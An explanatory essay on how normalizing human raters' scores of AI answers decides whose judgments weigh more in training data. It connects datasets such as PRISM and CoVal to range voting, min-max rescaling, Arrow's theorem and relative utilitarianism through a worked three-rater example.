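# Rating normalization as a decision about whose judgments weigh more

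## How individual ratings become a collective score, and what influence means

Rating normalization means rescaling each person's ratings before combining them with other people's. Researchers use it when several judges score the same things on one numerical scale, because some judges score high, some score low, and some keep to a narrow band in the middle. In AI development, the judges rate a model's answers, and developers use the pooled ratings to guide training. This seemingly routine step also determines how far each participant (each person whose ratings go into the pool) can move the result, which voting theory and welfare economics have long treated as a question of principle.

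### From a slider to a training signal

To build the public dataset PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models. Each participant typed an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues preferred a slider to a choice between two answers partly because it lets people express how strongly they prefer one answer, and partly because an analyst can turn ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. They acknowledged that slider positions are less comparable between people than rankings are. Participants used a wide range of the slider when comparing answers.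 Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM and found a median gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest ratings a participant gave to the opening answers in a conversation.

The analyst can keep the ratings as numbers and add or average them to give each answer a collective score, a single number that combines everybody's ratings of it. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate criteria, which were statements of what a good answer should do or avoid, from -10 to 10. An answer's score is a sum over the criteria it meets. Each criterion contributes its mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so sixteen raters give a criterion only twice the weight that one rater gives it. The researchers then divided the total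 by the highest achievable score, but they left each participant's own ratings unscaled. They also wrote that better aggregation methods may exist.

The other method discards the numbers early. If a participant gave one answer 80 and another 55, the analyst records only that this person preferred the first, which is called a preference pair. Four ratings from one person, without ties, yield six pairs. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) applied this method to scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. The study compared only hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, discarded ties, and used the pairs to train a reward model, a model whose scores for answers are then used to train an AI system.

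Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, lay out the standard version of this procedure. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends on the difference between their rewards, *R(a)* and *R(b)*:

$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting it means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers then train the language model toward high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the idealized optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where β sets how strongly training favors high rewards. Because the reward is in an exponent, small gaps can matter a good deal. If β times the gap between two answers' rewards is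 3, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 20. Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward can grow at this stage, and the same applies to errors in a collective score used as the reward.

Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, a technique called direct preference optimization. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM-X*, using pairs pooled across PRISM participants, and then invited 530 of the original participants back. On a scale from 0 to 100, these people rated the model trained on the pooled pairs 4.33 points above the off-the-shelf model. A version adapted to each individual gained only another 1.46 points. Most of the gain therefore came from pooled judgments, and so largely from other people's.

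### Why adding across people needs a comparison

Consider three participants, P, Q and R, who each rate the same four answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Participant | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 40 | 50 | 60 | 51 |
| R | 40 | 50 | 52 | 60 |

P admires A, likes B and sees almost no merit in C or D. Q and R keep their ratings between 40 and 60, put A last, and disagree about whether C or D is best. Four common rules give four different winners for this table: adding the ratings as they stand, stretching each person's ratings to the same range, giving each person's ratings the same standard deviation, and replacing the ratings with ranks.

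Considering what the ratings could mean helps show why no single way of adding them is the obvious one. In economics, an option's utility is a number that represents how much a person prefers it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if someone's choices among gambles meet four consistency conditions, then utilities can be assigned to the options so that the person always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Suppose P's ratings are utilities in this sense. P rates B at 70, seven tenths of the way from C to A, so P would find getting B for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C.

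If we multiply all of P's numbers by 5 and add 12, B still lies seven tenths of the way from C to A. The new numbers imply that P would accept and refuse the same gambles as before, so P's choices cannot distinguish the two sets. In general, if *u* represents a person's preferences, so does α*u* + β for any positive α and any β. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

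This freedom is harmless for one person but not for two, because multiplying P's utilities by 5 and leaving Q's alone can change which answer has the highest sum. P's and Q's choices give no reason to prefer either version. Adding the numbers therefore assumes an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's preference is stronger or weaker than another's, even if no one states it. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who said he would like to be a utilitarian but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

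Caradonna and Raines propose looking for a common unit of utility outside anyone's preferences. Suppose that giving each person *t* more units of some good raises each person's utility by exactly *t*. Then everyone's utilities are in units of that good, and it makes sense to compare one person's gain with another's loss. They prove that a planner who has such a unit, relies only on the comparisons of gains and losses that it allows, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must rank options by the sum of utilities. Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change that ranking, but changing the common unit generally does. For preferences over gambles, they show that several well-known welfare rules differ only in the common unit.

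A rating screen supplies no such good. The words at the ends of the slider are the same for everyone, but the distance between "Terrible" and "Perfect" may be greater for P than for Q. In the PRISM follow-up, Kirk and colleagues asked participants for the most they would hypothetically pay each week for each model, up to $10, but a dollar matters less to a rich participant than to a poor one. Caradonna and Raines find little justification for treating utilities measured in money as comparable between people, and construct a case in which adding them reverses the ranking of two tax reforms.

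Even careful measurement of each person's preferences leaves open the choice of normalization. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on features of an outcome and averages the lists, which it notes "requires fixing a common normalization". It scales each list so that the squares of the weights sum to 1, and mentions making the weights themselves sum to 1 as another option. Someone who cares about only one feature gets a weight of 1 either way. Someone who cares equally about four features gets four weights of 1/2 under the first scheme and four of 1/4 under the second. Relative to the person who cares about one feature, this person therefore counts twice as much under the first scheme as under the second, though nothing either of them said about transplants justifies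 the difference.

### Offset, divisor and pull

Most ways of rescaling ratings fit one formula. Write $r_{ia}$ for participant *i*'s rating of answer *a*. The collective score of *a* is

$$S(a) = \sum_i \frac{r_{ia} - c_i}{d_i}$$

Here the offset $c_i$ is the number that the rule subtracts from each of participant *i*'s ratings, and the divisor $d_i$ is the positive number by which it then divides the results. Leaving the ratings unchanged means using an offset of 0 and a divisor of 1 for everyone. A rank-based rule first replaces each rating with its rank among that participant's ratings, and can then use the same formula.

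The two numbers do very different work. Take any two answers and subtract one collective score from the other:

$$S(a) - S(b) = \sum_i \frac{r_{ia} - r_{ib}}{d_i}$$

If everyone rates every answer, subtracting 40 from all of Q's ratings lowers every answer's collective score by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. The same is true of subtracting a participant's mean or lowest rating from all of their ratings. But Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that in practice each evaluator sees only a small subset of the answers. In that case, the offset can change the order.

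The divisor acts as a weight. Halving someone's divisor has the same effect as counting that person twice. Multiplying everyone's divisor by the same number doesn't change the order of the answers, so only the ratios between divisors matter. The formula fails when a divisor is zero, which happens with real data. In PRISM's opening survey, where participants rated how important seven attributes of AI answers were to them, Chen and colleagues found that 33 of 1,396 people gave all seven the same rating. The standard deviation of each person's ratings was therefore zero, and the 33 dropped out of every analysis that required dividing by it. A participant who rates all the answers alike causes the same problem, though that person could not have affected the order of the answers anyway.

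A name for each term in the last sum will be useful. Participant *i*'s pull between *a* and *b* is

$$\frac{r_{ia} - r_{ib}}{d_i}$$

The pull is positive when the participant favours *a*, and *a* finishes ahead when the pulls add up to more than zero. With every divisor at 1, P's pull between A and C is 100, Q's is -20 and R's is -12. The total is 68, so A finishes ahead of C. If P's divisor rises to 10 while the other divisors and everyone's ratings stay the same, P's pull falls to 10, the total becomes -22, and C finishes ahead. The order flips once P's divisor passes 3.125.

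A person's pull depends on which two answers are being compared. Between C and D, again with divisors of 1, P's pull is -2, Q's is 9 and R's is -8. P, who far outweighed the others on A against C, has the weakest pull here. Yet P still decides the result, because D leads C by one point and would trail by one without P's pull. Anyone who says that a rule gives people an equal say therefore needs to specify what is equal, since people can have equal pull on one pair of answers and very unequal pull on another.

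### Correcting an instrument or allotting votes

There are two ways to understand an analyst's choice of divisors. The arithmetic above is the same in both, but they differ on what would justify the choice.

On the first interpretation, each participant has a strength of preference $u_{ia}$, measured in a unit common to everybody, and reports it as $r_{ia} = c_i + d_i u_{ia}$. The offset $c_i$ and divisor $d_i$ describe a scale habit, a tendency to use the high, low, wide or narrow part of the scale regardless of the answers being rated. Q and R may care about the choice as much as P does but avoid the ends of the slider. If so, adding the raw ratings gives their preferences too little weight, and dividing by the right $d_i$ corrects this. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) shows why analysts worry about scale habits. In its aesthetic judgments on a scale from 1 to 5, one annotator's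 scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another.

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *QoNext*, had more than 70 people rate AI answers that varied in accuracy, conciseness and speed. Before averaging the scores, they subtracted each rater's mean and divided by that rater's standard deviation "to eliminate individual scaling bias". They also removed as unreliable any rater whose scores had a rank correlation below 0.5 with the group's average. Removing these raters makes sense if everyone is measuring the same quantity and disagreement is a sign of error, but it would be strange if the ratings were votes.

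The second reading treats the divisor as a choice about how much each voter's ratings count. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators actually disagree, fitting one reward to all of them is a way of aggregating preferences and not just statistical estimation. There may be no common unit for comparing P's enthusiasm for A with Q's distaste for it, or there may be one that ratings cannot reveal. The divisor then sets how much P's ratings count against Q's, and it has to be defended much as a voting rule is, for example by its fairness or by how easily people could gain influence by exaggerating. Leaving the ratings unchanged needs the same kind of defence, because it sets every divisor to 1 and gives the most influence to whoever spreads their ratings widest.

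In the CoVal instructions, Hitzig and colleagues defined the size of a rating as how much the participant cares. If an analyst divided each person's ratings by that person's spread, a participant who cared mildly about everything would have as much weight as one who cared a great deal. On the first reading, that is a mistake if the mild ratings were sincere, and a correction if they came from a habit of avoiding large numbers. On the second, it may be deliberate, since elections also give lukewarm and passionate voters one vote each. Both readings can apply to the same person. Q may avoid the ends of the slider and also care less than P. Dividing by Q's spread then corrects for the habit but also inflates Q's preferences, and how much it does of each depends on how much of Q's narrow range comes from habit.

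## Adding ratings without rescaling: range voting and its weights

With every divisor left at 1, the ratings of P, Q and R add up to 180 points for A, 170 for B, 112 for C and 113 for D. A wins, although two of the three participants put A last.

P rates A 98 points above D, while Q and R together favor D by only 31. Q's ratings span 20 points and so do R's, so their combined difference on any pair of answers is at most 40. P's difference is larger than that on four of the six pairs. Q and R also fail to overturn P's preference on the other two: they favor B over A by 20 points against P's 30 for A, and their differences between C and D almost cancel out. The collective order is A, B, D, C, which is the same as P's own and would not change if Q and R were removed from the pool.

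### The same ballot for everyone

Voting theorists call this rule range voting or score voting. *Range voting* (Smith, 2000) analyses a version in which each voter gives every candidate a number from -1 to 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A slider from 0 to 100 works the same way, since only the zero point and the unit differ.

Smith points out that if voters could report utilities of any size, one dishonest voter could wreck the election by claiming an enormous utility for some candidate. Fixing the scale at 0 to 100 prevents this, because no voter can then add more than 100 points to one answer's lead over another. Within that limit, voters decide how much influence to use. P uses all 100 points on A against C, while Q and R never use more than 20 on any pair.

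One argument for the rule is that it counts how strongly people prefer one option to another. If the ratings in the example are sincere and a point means the same to everybody, then choosing D over A takes 98 points from P and gives Q and R only 31 between them. A rule that uses only the order of each person's preferences would count this as two people against one.

A different argument appeals to equality: everyone receives the same ballot, and Q could have rated C at 100 and A at 0. *Utilitarian collective choice and voting* (Hillinger, 2004) defends a rule that lets voters freely assign scores on a given scale, and Hillinger (2005) holds that nothing justifies restricting this freedom. On this view, dividing P's ratings by a larger number than Q's takes away influence that P was entitled to use and that Q chose not to use.

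This argument is stronger for elections than for rating studies. Voters who fill in a score ballot know they are voting, and can work out that spreading their scores more widely gives them more influence. The PRISM slider ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which encourages people to describe the answer. A participant who found four answers mediocre and rated them all near the middle described them accurately, but would lose influence in a raw total without having chosen to. Developers who want to rely on the equality argument should at least tell participants that the spread of their ratings determines their weight.

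Smith also offers evidence from simulations that compared 31 voting systems by Bayesian regret, the average amount by which the winner's total utility falls short of the best candidate's. Range voting had the lowest regret, whether the simulated voters were honest or strategic. Plurality voting, in which each person votes for one candidate, had 3 to 10 times as much regret with honest voters and 2.3 to 3 times as much with strategic ones. But calculating Bayesian regret requires adding utilities across voters, which assumes that such sums make sense. The results support range voting where people's utilities are comparable, but an analyst can't use them to find out whether P's 98 points really outweigh the other two participants' 31.

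### Exaggeration and approval voting

A beats B by only 10 points, and Q prefers B. If Q lowered A's rating from 40 to 29, B would win by a point. Q could do better still by giving 100 to C, their favourite, and 0 to everything else. If P and R change nothing, C then wins with 152 points to A's 140. R could make D win the same way, with 153 points to 140. Neither Q nor R would need to change their mind about any answer.

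The incentive to exaggerate is general. Suppose a voter values candidate *a* at $u_a$ and gives it $x_a$ points, and let $p_{ab}$ measure how likely *a* and *b* are to be nearly tied for first place. In a large election, Smith has a rational voter choose the ballot that maximizes

$$\sum_{a<b} p_{ab}\,(u_a - u_b)(x_a - x_b)$$

Each term is the chance that the voter's scores decide between a pair of options, multiplied by what is at stake for the voter. Giving *a* one more point changes the sum by $\sum_b p_{ab}(u_a - u_b)$, whether *a* already has 10 points or 90. The voter should therefore give *a* the maximum score if this amount is positive and the minimum if it is negative. If it is zero, every score is equally good.

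Information about other voters affects only which candidates get the maximum score. Smith proves that the best ballot for a voter who considers all ties equally likely gives the maximum to every candidate the voter values above the average of the whole field, and the minimum to the rest. A voter who has seen polls should give one of the two frontrunners the maximum and the other the minimum, then work through the remaining candidates in order of their chances. Raters therefore have reason to use only the ends of the scale even if they know nothing about other people's ratings.

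If everyone gives each candidate either the highest or the lowest rating, range voting becomes approval voting, in which people approve as many candidates as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. Discussing ballots that run from 0 to 1, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) write in *Relative Utilitarianism* that voters who want the greatest effect "should assign either 0 or 1 to every alternative", except perhaps in very small groups. In the example, suppose each participant gives 100 to the answers they sincerely rate above their own average and 0 to the others. P then supports A and B, while Q and R both support C and D. C and D tie for first place with 200 points each, and A, the winner under sincere ratings, ties with B for last place with 100.

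Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, give a formal version for large elections. On average, a score of 60 out of 100 has the same effect as a gamble that gives the candidate 100 points with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A strategic voter who is willing to give a 60 must be equally willing to take this gamble, and when many voters do, the expected totals stay the same. Any equilibrium with middle scores therefore has a counterpart with the same likely winners in which voters give only 0 or 100. This makes the equilibria of range voting and approval voting equivalent, however fine the scale.

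The proof holds only for an electorate so large that no single ballot noticeably alters the chances of a tie. AI answers often have only a handful of raters, and Nuñez and Laslier show that a middle score can then be the best choice. In their example, seven voters score three candidates 0, 1 or 2. One voter values the candidates at 6, 1 and 0, and is unsure how another voter will score the favourite. Giving the second choice 0 points risks letting the worst candidate win, and giving it 2 points ensures that it beats the favourite. Either way, the voter's expected utility is 1. Giving it 1 point leaves it tied with the worst candidate, and sometimes with the favourite as well, for an expected utility of 10/9.

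Actual voters are also less calculating than the theory assumes. Nuñez and Laslier cite experiments in which scales of various lengths and approval voting tended to elect the same candidate, though voters didn't crowd into the extreme scores. For raw totals, this mixed behaviour is in one respect worse than universal exaggeration, because voters who use both ends of the scale gain influence over those who don't, whereas everyone would have the same maximum influence if all voters used both ends.

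Defenders of range voting reply that sincere voters lose little. Shentrup (2017) writes in a forum post, *Sincere Score Voting is a good strategy*, that a sincere ballot is at least 91% as effective as a perfectly strategic one with three candidates, and at least 80% as effective with five. Shentrup adds that ordinary voters who try to calculate the ideal cut-off will often get it wrong, so they may do better by being sincere. But these figures are for voters who have already stretched their ballots to give their favourite the highest score and their least favourite the lowest.

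Smith's formula shows how much this condition matters for P, Q and R if their ratings are their true utilities and all ties are equally likely. The table gives each participant's best ballot and the share of that ballot's effect that their sincere ratings achieve.

| Participant | Best ballot for A, B, C, D | Effect of sincere ratings, as a share of the best ballot's |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 89% |
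| Q | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 19% |
| R | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 18% |

P's ratings already reach both ends of the scale, so the reply works for P. Q and R give up about four fifths of their possible effect by reporting what they think on a narrow range. (With only three participants, the formula is no more than an approximation, but the contrast comes almost entirely from the width of the ballots.)

### CoVal: raw ratings of what an answer should do

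OpenAI's CoVal is a public example of unscaled ratings in use. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that about a third of CoVal's roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, with others in Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile and elsewhere. All of them had to be able to read English, which OpenAI lists as a source of selection bias. In a raw total, a country's influence depends both on how many of its people take part and on how widely they spread their ratings.

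Hitzig and colleagues showed each participant up to 20 prompts on contested matters, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria on the scale from -10 to 10, where a negative number meant that an answer should avoid something. They could also write and rate their own criteria. They had first taken a quiz on writing good criteria, which included spotting badly calibrated weights. The quiz may have led them to use the numbers more similarly.

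Hitzig and colleagues removed unusable material, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. They released these as CoVal-full, along with a shorter version, CoVal-core, that keeps at most four criteria per prompt. To make the shorter version, they merged redundant criteria and looked for the ones that had the highest average ratings and didn't conflict with each other.

With *n* raters, whose ratings are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the fourth-root rule in CoVal-full gives a criterion a contribution of

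$$\frac{r_1 + \dots + r_n}{n} \times n^{1/4} = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_n}{n^{3/4}}$$

The divisor, $n^{3/4}$, is therefore the same for everyone who rated a given criterion, but it differs between criteria. With 16 raters it is 8, so a rating of 10 from one of them adds 1.25 to the contribution. Hitzig and colleagues did not show written-in criteria to other participants, so each had only one rater, its author. The divisor is then 1, and a rating of 10 adds the full 10. Each point that participants gave their own criterion counted eight times as much as a point they gave a criterion with 16 raters, and nobody else could rate their criterion down.

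Because participants' ratings stay unscaled, someone who rates every criterion 10 or -10 has five times the influence of someone who rates the same criteria 2 or -2. CoVal-core limits this effect because an answer's score is the share of the criteria that it meets. The size of the ratings still affects which criteria CoVal-core includes, but not how much each one counts.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three answers: the original crowd favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy additional criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger gaps in score made the preference easier to predict.

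Hitzig and colleagues also compared the scores with a single crowd ordering for each prompt. CoVal-full put 75% of the pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%. They built the crowd ordering by turning each person's ranking into positions and averaging the positions, so someone who strongly preferred the first answer counted the same as someone who barely did. The project therefore let raw intensity determine people's influence on the criteria, but used only ranks for the benchmark ordering.

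This limits what we can learn about raw ratings from the 75%. If intensities ought to count, a good score should sometimes disagree with an ordering that leaves them out, but the comparison counts every such disagreement as an error. The full and core scores ordered about 90% of pairs alike, so the exact weights probably mattered little for these answers. But both versions started from the same unscaled ratings, and the study did not test rescaling each participant's ratings first. Other researchers could run that test, since OpenAI has released the individual ratings. Hitzig and colleagues write that some ways of aggregating give more weight to strongly held views within a small group.

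### Putting the ratings in money

Another way to make raw ratings comparable is to choose a scale whose units mean something outside the study. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labelers to compare pairs of AI answers and state the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The dataset has more than 25,000 judgments. No money changed hands. The labelers reported that giving an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer per pair than just picking the better answer.

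Whitfill and Slocum wanted to measure how much better one answer is than another because training a model involves trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better style on two prompts. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. Two people could agree about which answer is better on every prompt and still disagree about which model is better, because they consider different prompts important. Their recorded choices would be identical, so no algorithm that uses only those choices can select the right model for both of them. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first model is better, by 100 to 0.4.

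The experiments suggest that the amounts contain real information. In one test, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices alone. In a full training run, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% without. When each case was weighted by willingness to pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On purely stylistic differences, training on choices did better, with 66.7% against 55.6% for training on amounts. One would expect these results from a method that gives more weight to the more important cases.

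Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar has constant value to the person paying, so a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements to that person. This doesn't establish that a dollar expresses the same strength of preference from one labeler as from another. Comparing labelers requires the further assumption that a dollar is worth the same to each of them.

If people with more money value each dollar less, adding raw dollar amounts gives richer raters more weight. Economists often make the simplifying assumption that a person's utility from money is the logarithm of their income *y*. Paying a small amount *w* then lowers their utility by about *w*/*y*, so someone who would gain *u* from the better answer will pay up to about *u* times *y*. Suppose two raters have weekly incomes of $200 and $2,000, and the better answer is worth 0.001 in utility to each. The first will pay 20 cents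 and the second $2, so the second counts ten times as much in a raw total even though both care equally. A ceiling, like the $10 a week in the PRISM follow-up, limits this effect but doesn't change the tenfold difference between these two raters.

Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's dollar amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. Under the logarithmic assumption, income multiplies all of a person's amounts by the same factor, so this division removes its effect. It also removes any overall difference in how much labelers care. An analyst who knew the labelers' incomes could divide by those instead, which would remove the effect of income but keep the differences in how much labelers care.

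They justify the division on the grounds that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. That theorem covers a single constant applied to every prompt. In the training data, each pair of answers was judged by only one labeler. Dividing by a different number for each labeler therefore scales different judgments by different constants, which can change the trade-offs the trained model makes. The medical correction from the earlier example would lose half its weight if its labeler's amounts varied twice as much as everyone else's.

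The division is easier to defend because Whitfill and Slocum say their goal is to serve one preference, that of the model's developer, and explicitly not to aggregate preferences across people. The five labelers are then estimating the developer's preference rather than voting on their own, so differences in the spread of their ratings may well be differences in calibration.

For part of the data, Whitfill and Slocum replaced dollars with a reference improvement. Labelers set its value at 1 and valued every other improvement relative to it. This removes the effect of income entirely, but a labeler's influence now depends on how much they care about the reference improvement. A labeler who cares little about it will give large numbers to everything else, and so will count for more in a raw total than one who considers it important.

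## Min-max rescaling and relative utilitarianism

Min-max rescaling stretches each participant's ratings to fill the same range, however much of the slider that person used. The analyst subtracts the participant's lowest rating and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest:

$$\frac{r_{ia} - \min_b r_{ib}}{\max_b r_{ib} - \min_b r_{ib}}$$

Each person's worst answer gets 0 and their best gets 1. P's divisor is 100, while Q and R each have a divisor of 20.

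| Participant | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Q | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| R | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.57 |

B wins, and A falls from first place to last. Q and R each have five times as much influence relative to P as they had in the raw totals. P no longer outweighs the other two in the comparison between A and B, because P favors A by 0.30 while Q and R together favor B by 1.00.

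The rule gives every participant a pull of 1 between their own best and worst answers, but their pulls on other pairs can still differ a lot. Between B and C, P has a pull of 0.70 toward B, while Q has 0.50 toward C and R has 0.10 toward C, so P puts B ahead even though the other two prefer C. An analyst who cares more about people's typical pull than their largest could divide by the standard deviation instead.

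Voting theorists call this rule normalized range voting. *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (Menton, 2010) motivates it by voters' incentive to exaggerate. The rule stretches every ballot to both ends of the scale, as a strategic voter would. On a scale from 0 to 5, it turns scores of 4, 1 and 0 into 5, 1.25 and 0. Voters still have a reason to distort the scores in between. For example, if Q lowered B's score from 50 to 40, C would win.

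With only two answers, min-max rescaling gives the preferred one 1 and the other 0. This amounts to majority voting, which ignores how strongly people prefer an answer. If an analyst rescaled each prompt separately in Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical correction and the two improvements in style would all become differences of 1, and the more stylish model would win. Rescaling by each participant's highest and lowest ratings across all prompts avoids this.

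### Dropping the answer that came last

Suppose the analyst removes A because it came last, then rescales again. B is now P's best answer, so P's divisor falls from 100 to 70. A was the worst answer for both Q and R, so their divisors fall from 20 to 10. The new totals are 1.00 for B, 1.20 for C and 1.13 for D, so C wins and B drops from first place to last, even though nobody changed a rating.

Rescaling reverses the order of B and C because it increases the raters' preferences by different proportions. P's rating of B exceeds its rating of C by 0.70 before rescaling and 1.00 after. Q and R prefer C, and their margins double, from 0.50 to 1.00 for Q and from 0.10 to 0.20 for R. B's total therefore goes from 0.10 above C's to 0.20 below it.

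This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* defines this condition as requiring that society's comparison of two options depend only on people's preferences between those two. Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet this condition and four others. The other four are that the rule must handle any individual preferences, respect unanimous ones, always produce an ordering without cycles, and not simply follow one person. Raw totals avoid this particular reversal as long as people keep their ratings, because removing A then moves B up to first place.

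The choice of answers to include therefore gives an analyst some control over the result. B wins when all four answers are included, C wins when A is left out, and D beats B by two votes to one when they are the only two. Menton studied election organizers who add or remove candidates to get the winner they want. Under normalized range voting, working out which candidates to add or remove is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every large election. With only four answers, however, anyone can check all eleven sets of two or more.

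Even an answer that everybody dislikes can change how much each participant's ratings count. Suppose the study includes a garbled answer as an attention check, and all three participants rate it 0. P's divisor remains 100, but those of Q and R rise from 20 to 60. A climbs from last place to second, 0.03 behind B. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow criticized the 0-to-1 rule for this kind of sensitivity and called it "extremely unsatisfactory". They develop an alternative that measures each person's range only over undominated options, those for which no other option or lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Their method would exclude the garbled answer, but it would not prevent the reversal when A is removed, because A is P's favourite and so nothing dominates it.

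One defence of violating independence is that comparing intensities requires it. Dhillon and Mertens open their abstract with a quotation that makes this argument. To learn that one person prefers *x* to *y* more strongly than another prefers *y* to *x*, we have to see how both people compare *x* and *y* with other options. For P, A is one of those other options. With A in the pool, P's 70-point gap between B and C is seven tenths of the gap between P's best and worst answers. Without A, it is P's largest gap, so it counts as a full unit.

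*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives a small example of what independence rules out. One person values three options at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. The third option is nearly ideal for both when α is close to 1 and nearly the worst for both when α is close to 0. Independence would force society to rank the three options the same way for every α strictly between 0 and 1. The min-max totals are 1, 1 and 2α, so the third option comes first when α is above one half and last when it is below.

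The defence supports using A's ratings as information about P, Q and R, but not discarding that information once A is no longer a candidate. An analyst could keep the divisors calculated from all four answers and choose only among B, C and D, and B would still win. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) agrees that Arrow's condition is too strict, partly because it makes a rule insensitive to intensity, but argues for a weaker condition that would still exclude spoilers, candidates whose presence makes another candidate lose the election. Recalculating the divisors gives up some protection against spoilers too, because A came last and its presence kept C from winning.

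### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism is a welfare rule that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. If ratings are utilities, this is the same as adding min-max rescaled ratings. Dhillon and Mertens named the rule, but the idea is much older. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, report that Arrow's 1951 book discussed it and credited Abraham Kaplan, and that authors have criticized it almost as often as they have proposed it.

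Dhillon and Mertens proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a set of seven axioms. A commentary, *Trying to understand Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting* (2010), paraphrases the axioms, though its author admits to guessing at the meaning of some. In plain words they are roughly these:

- If everyone is indifferent between all the options, so is society.
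- Society is not indifferent in every case.
- If only one person has any preferences, society does not always oppose that person.
- Exchanging two people's preferences makes no difference to the result.
- If someone who was indifferent to everything comes to like two options equally, and better than a third, this does not by itself reverse society's preference between the two.
- If one person's preferences change gradually and society's ranking approaches some limit, society ends up with that ranking or with complete indifference.
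- Removing an option does not affect the ranking of the rest if everyone considers it exactly as good as some lottery over them.

The last axiom replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Dhillon and Mertens say this is the main way they weaken Arrow's conditions. They wanted to drop the requirement that society ignore changes in the intensity of preferences, so their axiom requires only redundant options to be irrelevant. Suppose a fifth answer, E, received 50 from P, 50 from Q and 46 from R, each exactly halfway between that person's ratings for A and C. If the ratings are utilities, everyone finds E as good as a coin toss between A and C, so adding or removing E must not change the order of the other answers. Min-max rescaling meets this requirement because E never sets anyone's highest or lowest rating. A isn't redundant, because P prefers it to every lottery over B, C and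 D, so the axiom permits the reversal that follows its removal.

Dhillon and Mertens also narrow the range of preferences that a rule must handle by assuming that people rank lotteries by expected utility. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that this assumption alone does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result, which still holds if one keeps full independence.

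Börgers and Choo also give a simpler derivation of relative utilitarianism, starting from a theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955. Suppose that every individual and a planner who chooses for society rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose also that the planner approves any change that benefits someone and harms no one. Then the planner must be maximizing a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights. The theorem does not specify the weights, so a planner could give extra weight to someone with unusual preferences, or hardly any to someone with what the planner considers bad taste.

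The planner's choices can reveal these weights. Suppose a change matters only to P and Q. For P, it is as bad as moving 10 percentage points of probability from A, P's best answer, to C, P's worst. For Q, it is as good as moving 20 points from Q's worst answer to Q's best. If the planner is indifferent to this change, then P has twice as much weight as Q when both people's utilities run from 0 to 1.

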